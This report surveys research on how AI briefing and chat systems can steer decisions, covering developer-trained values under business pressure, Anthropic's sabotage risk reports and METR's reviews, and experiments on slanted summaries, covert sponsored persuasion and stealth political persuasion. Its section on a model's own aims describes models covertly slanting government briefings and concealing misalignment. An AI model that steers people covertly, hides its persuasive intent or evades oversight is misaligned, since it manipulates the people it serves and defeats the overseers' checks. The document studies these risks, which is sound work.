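A ministry can write its own system prompt, but the model still has the values its developer trained into it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examined how far these values restrict the advice an organisation can get. A behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce after *alignment training*, in which a developer adjusts a model towards chosen values such as safety and honesty.

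Park wrote 20 business decisions with two defensible options each. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination below the legal limit but rising. The company can halt production to find the source, which fits the values developers train for, or carry on and monitor, which serves a legitimate business aim. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three pressures: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model's majority answer switched to the business option.

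The comparison included Meta's small Llama model before and after alignment training, along with small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The results below cover only decisions where a model at first favoured the option in line with developers' values.

| Model | Chose that option, neutral wording | Chose it under pressure | Majority reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 |
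| Llama after alignment training | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 |

To explain the pattern, Park assumes that training limits how far a model can depart from its default. The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model picks its default option with probability p, bringing it to even odds requires a divergence of −½ ln[4p(1 − p)], which is 0.51 when p is 0.9, 1.61 when p is 0.99 and 2.76 when p is 0.999. A default that looks only slightly firmer can therefore be much harder to overturn. Nobody outside the developer can observe the limit, but the aligned Llama model behaved roughly as predicted. Pressure reversed two of the four decisions that required the least divergence and none of the nine that required the most.

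The reversal counts exaggerate the contrast, though, because they depend on where a model starts as well as how far it moves. Pressure shifted GPT-5 mini by 26 percentage points on average, more than the 15 points for Llama before alignment training, but GPT-5 mini started further from the point of reversal. That Llama model also split almost evenly over the full set of 20 decisions, which may reflect a weak grasp of the questions as much as open-mindedness.

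The experiment used deliberately simple prompts, so it does not establish Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem. A ministry that spelled out its policy over several pages might change the system's recommendations more. A fixed recommendation is also not always steering by the definition used here, since a well-informed manager with time to reflect might well halt the factory too. Fixed recommendations can also protect an organisation from bad decisions it would make under pressure.

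Models from different suppliers differ in how easily pressure changes their advice. When decisions set the organisation's interests against the welfare of outsiders, pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's answer in 78 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 11 per cent. Two ministries with the same policy but different suppliers could get opposite advice about whether to build a barrier that protects a town but floods a few farms. The officials might never realise that the disagreement came from their choice of supplier.

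Alignment training also changed whose interests the model put first. Park asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups in eight generic decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers 8 per cent. Afterwards, it put shareholders first 28 per cent of the time and customers 42 per cent. The weights it gave the groups were about as unequal as before, so neither version would suit an organisation that wants a neutral adviser.

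Park suggests that organisations test for these tendencies before they buy a system and again after every update, since an update can shift them. This assumes that the organisation wants to know about them. Park also speculates that managers may prefer to delegate the decisions that divide them, because the system's fixed preferences settle the argument. The developer's values would then have the most influence on the decisions people disagree about most.

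### Aims of the model's own

Finally, a model could slant information to further aims that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Anthropic has included "decision sabotage within major governments" in its list of routes to catastrophe since its pilot assessment of an earlier model (Anthropic, 2025). In this scenario, a model helps determine which information and ideas reach important decision-makers, and uses that position to influence government action in its own interest.

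In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by its models, across eight pathways, as "very low but not negligible". It attributed most of that risk to the use of its models at AI companies, and a large majority of the rest to their use in governments. According to the company, a model trying to steer officials and their advisers would have to choose strategically what to show them over many interactions, without becoming obvious enough to raise concern.

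Anthropic thinks the risk is low mainly because sustained steering would require a model to have a consistent aim, and it had found no sign of one in Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. A model that misbehaved only in rare, unusual circumstances could not steer people in a sustained way. But Anthropic's evidence that this finding applied to government work came from "a few very lightweight assessments", and its limited view of how governments use its models made realistic testing harder. It also could not fully rule out that an adversary had planted hidden behaviour in a model.

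Anthropic gave moderate weight to governments' caution about new technology, noting that AI models were not known for being highly reliable. This safeguard weakens as models improve and officials come to trust them. The company gave little weight to monitoring, because it sees much less of what its models do for outside customers than of what they do internally. It still thought operators would have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable recommendations.

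Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, which covered more capable models, raised the rating from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company thought it "very unlikely" that it had failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment. It judged catastrophic harm from use outside Anthropic, including by governments, unlikely compared with harm from internal use. But it considered such harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment behind it was already known or arose only in particular contexts. Much of the argument depends on models being unable to conceal misaligned behaviour, since otherwise a clean record would be weak evidence that they are aligned.

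METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from earlier models was low. Reviewing the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again thought the risk was most likely low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of their training or safeguards. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable.

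Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, although METR says the company made no redactions and that its conclusions did not change.

The ratings also cover only catastrophic outcomes, while the ministry's question is broader. A briefing system could make a ministry approve somewhat too many barriers every year and still be consistent with a rating of "low", or even "very low".

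### How strong the evidence is for each cause

Deliberate changes by operators are the best established cause, because owners have openly altered their systems' political answers and sometimes announced the change beforehand. Sycophancy is also well documented in systems that people use, and OpenAI has linked one episode to user ratings. Park's tests found built-in values in commercial models, but they used invented decisions rather than an organisation's daily work.

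The evidence that models learn to single out vulnerable users, or to change people so that they give better ratings later, comes from simulations. Nobody has shown that a deployed model does either. No public experiment has even tested, in a realistic ministry, whether a model would slant government briefings to serve its own aims, so that concern depends on arguments about the goals and abilities future models might have.

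This order reflects both how common each cause is and how easily outsiders can see it. Anyone can ask Grok the same question on two successive days and compare the answers, but a model that manipulated one user in fifty, or slowly pursued aims of its own, would leave much less evidence.

The causes also differ in how well they could produce the consistent push needed to erode human control. An operator's instruction or a built-in value affects every user of a system at once and in the same direction, whether or not the model has goals of its own. Companies therefore control most of what a ministry would have to worry about today, and they are identifiable and have contracts and legal duties.

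## How far AI summaries and recommendations move a single choice

A slant that reaches every user of a system matters only if it changes what people decide. Experimenters can measure this with a comparison group that sees the same material without the slant. In the experiments so far, the slant changed anywhere from almost no choices to about four in ten, depending heavily on whether the system only reorders the options or argues for one of them.

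### A one-sided summary of balanced evidence

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested slanted summaries by showing 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about a disputed health topic: raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic listed the same twelve results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Four fifths of the participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from those twelve results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore added no facts, and the search results also covered the side it did not emphasise.

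On a six-point scale, attitudes moved 0.38 points towards a favourable summary and 0.40 points towards an unfavourable one. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 60th percentile.

The AI summaries changed people's attitudes more than their intentions, such as whether to drink raw milk, or their views on policy. Unfavourable summaries shifted intentions and policy views by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation each. Favourable summaries had effects too small to distinguish from zero, although the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy views.

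The effect of a quarter-standard-deviation shift in attitudes depends on how close people already are to changing their minds. Suppose officials' opinions of a flood barrier follow a bell curve and 50 in 100 would approve it. A favourable shift of that size raises the number to 60, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 40. If only 5 in 100 would have approved it, the favourable shift raises the number to 8. A slanted summary would therefore change more decisions when opinion is evenly split than when it is lopsided. These figures treat attitudes as decisions and may overstate the effect, because intentions moved less than attitudes did.

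Favourable summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic, and on people who trusted AI more. Xu and colleagues asked participants how well they knew the topic only after showing them the page, so the summary may have influenced those answers. The page had invented web addresses, participants could not click on anything, and they typically finished the study in under five minutes.

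The summaries in this experiment were deliberately one-sided, unlike most ordinary summaries. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries by four older language models with the product reviews and news interviews they were based on. Most of the models changed the overall framing in about 15 per cent of cases without being told to, and one small model did so in about 35 per cent. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In a ministry's briefings, the same change would make good projects look slightly less promising than they were, a milder distortion than the one Xu and colleagues created.

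### When people also read the originals

An official who reads a slanted briefing may still open the documents behind it. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading the originals corrects the impression a summary leaves. In the study, 278 people imagined buying four Amazon products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some bin bags. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other.

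The researchers took Amazon's own AI summaries and reversed only the judgments in them, changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up", for example. The reviews were real, and either all favourable or all unfavourable. Each participant saw every combination of summary and reviews, including a favourable summary paired with unfavourable reviews.

Summaries moved people's attitudes by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points when people read it before the reviews and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. Reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. Negative summaries moved people more than positive ones, though part of that gap may come from the scale, since a product already rated well has more room to fall than to rise.

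When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews usually had more influence. In those cases, reading the reviews left people's attitudes unchanged 23 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for reading the summary. One participant explained, "I listen to people over AI." Wang and colleagues had predicted that the summary would have more influence.

People underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28 per cent. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and a source can be helpful without changing anyone's mind. Still, the result is a reason to doubt officials who say they treat the briefing as background and decide for themselves.

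The findings are encouraging because they suggest that an official who read the hydrologist's letter after a reassuring briefing would probably give the letter more weight. But Wang and colleagues showed every participant four short reviews, which take a minute or two to read. A ministry's file has thousands of documents, and the official has to choose to open them.

### How often people open the sources

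Internet search offers the best data on whether people check a summary's sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google shows with its results. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1 per cent of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when the page had no overview.

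Those figures alone do not show that overviews keep people from clicking, since questions that produce an overview may also be easier to answer without opening anything. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the Pew data and found that the gap remained after they adjusted for the wording of each search and each person's habits, but they did not claim that overviews caused it.

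In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested how AI Overviews affect clicks to outside websites. In their experiment, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that would normally produce an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overviews were hidden. The share of these searches that led to no outside website was 72 per cent with an overview and 54 per cent without one.

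More than 95 per cent of participants in both groups reported no change to their search pages or were unsure. Hiding the overviews also made no difference to how easily people felt they could find information or how they rated the quality of the results, so those who read fewer sources felt no worse informed. Similarly, asking officials in a ministry whether they were happy with their briefings would probably not reveal that they had stopped opening the files.

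Hiding the overview almost doubled the number of clicks, from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, when it was at the top of the page, but changed nothing when Google had placed it lower down. Google may put overviews lower for different kinds of question, so the comparison does not prove that position caused the difference. In a later summary of the work, Agarwal and Sen report that citations inside the overviews drew about 8 per cent of all clicks.

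Chatbots seem to send people to their sources even less often. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, examined desktop browsing records from US households between October 2024 and July 2025. Users visited an outside website in 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 per cent of Google searches. Among households that used ChatGPT, 74 per cent followed no recorded link from it in those ten months. But many people use ChatGPT for tasks that involve no source to visit, such as drafting an email or working through a sum.

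A search can succeed without a click, as when someone reads a shop's closing time and leaves. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, call this "good abandonment" and argue that clicks alone cannot show whether a search succeeded. The overall loss of readers can be small. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated that AI Overviews cut search traffic to English Wikipedia by about 5 per cent, a figure that includes searches that showed no overview.

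In one large experiment, AI answers led people to explore more. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's archive in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. Some saw only the usual list of articles, while others also saw an AI answer above it that cited up to five of them. With the AI answer, the share of searches that led to a click on a cited article rose by 14 percentage points, and the share that led to a click in the ordinary list fell by 21 points. People read less per search but searched 29 per cent more often, so each read about 6 per cent more in articles overall. They also covered a wider range of topics, counting the AI answers.

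Newspaper readers who search an archive are usually curious about a subject, while many Google users want a fact. An official might search for either reason, depending on the file and the time of day. Wider coverage is also weak evidence about slant. Lee and colleagues inferred the topics of the AI answers from the articles those answers cited, and they point out that a summary can cover many topics and still leave out qualifications or favour one account.

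### Putting an option first and arguing for it

A briefing system can favour a project by listing it first or by making a case for it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared these two methods in an experiment with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models from late 2025.

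The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. If promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Any excess over that measures the effect of the promotion.

One group used the search page, which listed sponsored books first. A second group used a chatbot that also showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three groups used a chatbot with instructions to persuade them to pick a sponsored book. One of these three also received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. For another, the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

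| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Estimated share of other choices redirected | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 9% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 52% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 44% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 26% | 9.5% |

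The estimates in the third column are calculated from the 20 per cent baseline. Without promotion, about 80 people in 100 would have picked an unsponsored book. If 61.2 pick a sponsored book instead of 20, the chatbot has redirected 41.2 of those 80, or just over half. This assumes that the promotion put nobody off a sponsored book they would otherwise have chosen.

Listing sponsored books first had little effect. The result for the search page was statistically indistinguishable from 20 per cent, and the chatbot that only listed them first did slightly better than chance. Persuasion redirected many choices, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences among the five models. The instruction to persuade therefore mattered much more than the conversation itself.

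The chatbots did much of this by playing down the alternatives. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often described the unsponsored books flatly or attached warnings to them. Flat descriptions and warnings were the tactics most strongly associated with success, though this association may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. They rarely fabricated information. A briefing system could play down a rival design for the flood barrier in the same way, by giving it one dull sentence and two caveats, and an official who checked every statement might find nothing false.

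Labels helped less than the researchers had predicted. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant, and given the margins of error, the labels may have had no effect or may have cut the rate by as much as 12 points. The researchers also ran the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single trial. More than half of the people who received a warning and saw the labels still chose a promoted book.

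Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and accuracy was low mainly because so few noticed any. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6 per cent reported bias, but those who did usually identified the right books. Hiding its intent also made the chatbot less persuasive, because it had to tone down its sales talk. An operator who wanted to steer people would therefore have to give up some influence to stay hidden, but redirecting about a fifth of all choices almost unnoticed would probably be enough for most operators.

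People were no less attached to the books they had been persuaded to choose. Before learning about the sponsorship, participants could swap their book for one dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers then explained the experiment, named the sponsored books and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, so most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

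Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that most participants didn't much care which book they got. In every condition, more than 60 per cent preferred a dollar to a book worth about seven. Someone that indifferent is easy to redirect and has little reason to feel cheated afterwards. (Participants believed throughout that they would receive the book. Logistical problems meant the researchers eventually paid them its price.)

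Ranking had a weak effect in the book experiment, but it probably matters more in a ministry's archive. The chatbot showed only a few books at a time, so participants could see the sponsored book alongside its rivals. In an archive of thousands of documents, ranking largely determines which ones an official sees. Similarly, Agarwal and Sen found that people left the ordinary results unopened when an overview appeared above them. Ranking also came before persuasion in the book experiment, since the chatbot could argue only about books that its search had retrieved. Once someone has a few options to compare, however, the experiment suggests that what the system writes about them matters far more than their order.

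### Advice that mostly improves decisions

The persuasive chatbots had instructions to promote something whether or not it suited the user. Advice from a system without such instructions can also change many decisions, and most of the changes may be for the better. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight AI models, and could then change their answers.

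Average accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. Participants changed their answers in about 28 per cent of cases, and in 2.8 per cent they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. With GPT-5.1, participants corrected a mistake in 25.6 per cent of cases and made a new one in 2.4 per cent, compared with 15.1 and 6.6 per cent with a small open model.

Cheng and colleagues were most interested in the harmful changes, which they attribute partly to *rhetorical misalignment*, in which a model presents accurate information in a way that leads people to a worse decision. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and no hearing complaint needed no treatment, but switched to a wrong answer after reading in the AI analysis that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss.

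The human experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of content, because participants never saw the same facts in neutral language. For that comparison, the researchers used language models to simulate two readers, one reasoning carefully and one prone to common biases. When the facts were the same, the two readers disagreed about 1 per cent of the time after reading GPT-5.1's text and about 15 per cent of the time after reading a small Llama model's. If real readers respond similarly, damage from wording alone may be rare with stronger models. An operator could still instruct a strong model to slant its wording, as was done in the book experiment.

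Participants also resisted much of the bad advice. When they started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, they switched to a wrong answer 10.3 per cent of the time. When they started with a wrong answer and the model gave the right one, they corrected themselves 36.4 per cent of the time. But they also corrected themselves 17.4 per cent of the time when both they and the model were wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from taking a second look at the question, but the experiment had no separate group to measure that effect.

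Most of these changes were not steering as defined here, because they moved people towards the answer a fully informed person would give. A ministry that banned AI briefings to protect its officials' independence might prevent many more good corrections than bad ones. But an official who has learned from experience to accept good advice will be inclined to accept a slanted recommendation too.

### Officials are not shoppers

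None of these experiments tested officials at work, and the best evidence of a large effect comes from an experiment in which people chose a book. An official approving a flood barrier has more reason to be careful, because objectors may sue, auditors may ask for reasons, and colleagues may know the site. The official can also consult a hydrologist, whereas Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to look up the books elsewhere.

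Expertise should help too, if the official has it. Xu and colleagues found that favourable summaries moved people less when they knew the topic, and participants with medical training kept most of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. But the medically trained participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. An official typically reads the briefing first and has no earlier judgment to defend. In the Amazon experiment, a summary had the most influence when people read it first.

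A decision can also matter a lot to the public but little to the person making it. An official who cares a great deal whether the barrier holds may not mind which of five similar contractors is shortlisted, and may treat that choice much as the participants treated their books. A persuasive briefing would probably have the most effect on routine choices like this, which are also the ones an official is least likely to check.

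Experiments with trained professionals and realistic files would show how much smaller or larger the effect is at work. Researchers could give officials the same file with briefings that differed only in whether they mentioned the hydrologist's letter, and compare approval rates. They would need many officials to detect an effect as small as the one Xu and colleagues measured. If a slanted briefing raised approvals from 50 to 60 per cent, they would need nearly 400 officials in each group by a standard calculation, which is more than many ministries have working on such decisions.

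## Whether influence on opinions builds up over weeks

A slight shift in an official's opinion matters more if it lasts until the next briefing, which can then add to it. The experiments on one-sided summaries and sponsored books measured people's responses immediately, so they cannot show whether such shifts last or build up. The best evidence on lasting effects comes from political studies in which researchers had chatbots argue with voters and sometimes questioned the same voters again months later.

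### What one conversation does

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 participants in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. Across 707 issues, a typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

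Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point to its effect. Its instructions mattered more, since a model told to rely on facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

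The more persuasive models mostly made more claims. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. However, accuracy fell. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opponents by 26.5 points, but almost 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

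The persuasion does not seem to have depended on the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. A briefing system that can draw on thousands of real documents would not run out so soon, and might persuade just as well while staying accurate.

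*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation shifted people's opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message did.

Preferences between candidates were harder to shift, at least in the United States. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two or three points out of 100. Waldron reports that chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before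 their 2025 elections. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, roughly one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, said they had changed how they intended to vote.

### How quickly the effect fades

About a third of the effect on American voters remained a month later. In the UK study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

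Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems changed people's minds more than elite debaters and professional fundraisers did, but this advantage vanished when they limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. They questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a one-pound bonus, but it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

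Other effects last for different lengths of time. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot that explained Republican views, but most of that added warmth had gone within a week. By contrast, in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), the effect on people's willingness to doubt their own beliefs was as large after two weeks as on the first day.

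Influence can build up over repeated conversations even if each shift in opinion fades, but the fading limits the total. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points and 40 per cent of the shift remains a month later. If the person has one such conversation every month and each adds its full 10 points, the total shift will be 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, levelling off just below 17. With one conversation a week and the same rate of fading, the ceiling is around 50 points. That is hard to believe, because a tenth conversation about the same policy presumably adds less than the first. Measuring how much less would require an experiment with repeated exposure.

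### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran such an experiment. They built a chatbot platform similar to commercial ones, with web search, file uploads and voice, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After the voters had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. They paid everyone for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

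The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen without conditions. Velez and colleagues expected opinions about it to be easy to change, because few Americans have settled views on it. They also expected the topic to be easy to bring up in conversations about jobs or money. In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view. It could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without that instruction.

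The remaining 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in the earlier survey experiments. The two results are unusually easy to compare because the same project measured both kinds of persuasion on the same topic.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
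| 95% confidence interval | just below 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The stealth estimate comes from the 2,566 people who completed the final survey. Its confidence interval just includes zero, although it passed the preregistered one-sided test. The hidden instruction may therefore have had a small effect, but even the top of the interval is only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable difference between the groups, and the estimates did not clearly rise from week to week.

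The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and did so in about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations overall. Velez and colleagues had expected it to bring up the subject with almost everyone in that group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third of them. The researchers then gave all groups a daily news story about the economy and some suggested topics of conversation, and by the end the chatbot had brought up basic income with 60 per cent of the stealth group.

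Some users were suspicious. The stealth group rated the platform about 0.13 points higher than the control group did on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These average differences are small, and the stealth group did not detectably cut their use of the chatbot during the eight weeks.

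The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial effect was small. The experiment therefore cannot show how long the effect of either the hidden instruction or the open conversation lasted.

### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden instruction (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations), and the lack of openings to argue for the assigned side explains only part of the gap. The instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The lack of openings therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and a factor of about five remains to be explained.

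Weaker exposure probably explains much of it. Someone who asked for help with a household budget got a passing remark about basic income, while someone in an open conversation had agreed to discuss the subject and got four times as many words on it. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, as both studies led by Hackenburg suggest, a sentence or two should have little effect.

Some of the stealth conversations' effect may also have faded before the survey. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people in the stealth group had last read about basic income days or weeks before the survey. The estimated effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. This pattern is only suggestive, because people were not randomly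 assigned to have recent openings.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether the effect was larger among people whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot more openings to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's opinions moved no further. This is limited evidence against accumulation, because an effect proportional to the number of conversations would have moved the top third only about 0.03 standard deviations further, which is too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

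A chatbot's influence seems to depend heavily on whether people are paying attention to the subject. In a test before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and instructed it to present social media more favourably to a randomly chosen group. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The same kind of instruction had little effect when the chatbot had to wait for an opening to raise the subject.

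DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, also found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased. But people can notice an attempt at persuasion and still be persuaded. Participants in the open conversations on basic income were much more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet it still shifted their opinions.

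### Which kinds of steering remain untested

The eight-week experiment is good evidence that a company could not quietly shift public opinion on a political issue just by adding a line to a general-purpose chatbot's instructions. To have more effect, the company would need the chatbot to raise the issue more often or argue harder, and either would be easier to detect. Political conversations are also rare. According to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, only about half a per cent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Even so, the researchers accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

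An official who opens a briefing on a flood barrier has already chosen the subject and expects a recommendation, so any slant in the recommendation reaches them every time. Their situation is more like the paid discussion of social media than like the eight weeks of ordinary chat.

The experiment also tested only arguments that the chatbot added to a conversation. A system that left out the hydrologist's letter, or ranked it last in the search results, would show the official nothing to object to. The researchers did not test a model trained to persuade or one that drew on biased sources, and they mention both as ways a determined company might have a larger effect.

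The chatbot was also usually arguing against a view on national policy that the participant already held. Officials often have no settled view on practical questions, such as how much weight to give a soil survey. The experiment with sponsored books did test a practical choice, but only one, and nobody knows whether the effect would persist over fifty such choices.

An AI system that briefs officials could steer a ministry's decisions even if its influence on their opinions did not build up. Suppose each briefing raises the chance of approval by 5 percentage points and the official has forgotten it by the next morning. Over 200 projects, the ministry would still approve about 10 more than it otherwise would, because the system briefs the official again before each decision. Fading gives much less protection to an official who reads a briefing and signs the same afternoon than to a voter who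 argues with a chatbot once and votes months later. Officials might learn to discount the system's advice over time, especially if they saw the results of their decisions, but experiments on political persuasion cannot settle whether they would.

### What social media feeds suggest

For many years, social media feeds have selected and ranked what people see. Experiments on these feeds test the effects of that selection and ranking, which the eight-week chatbot experiment did not.

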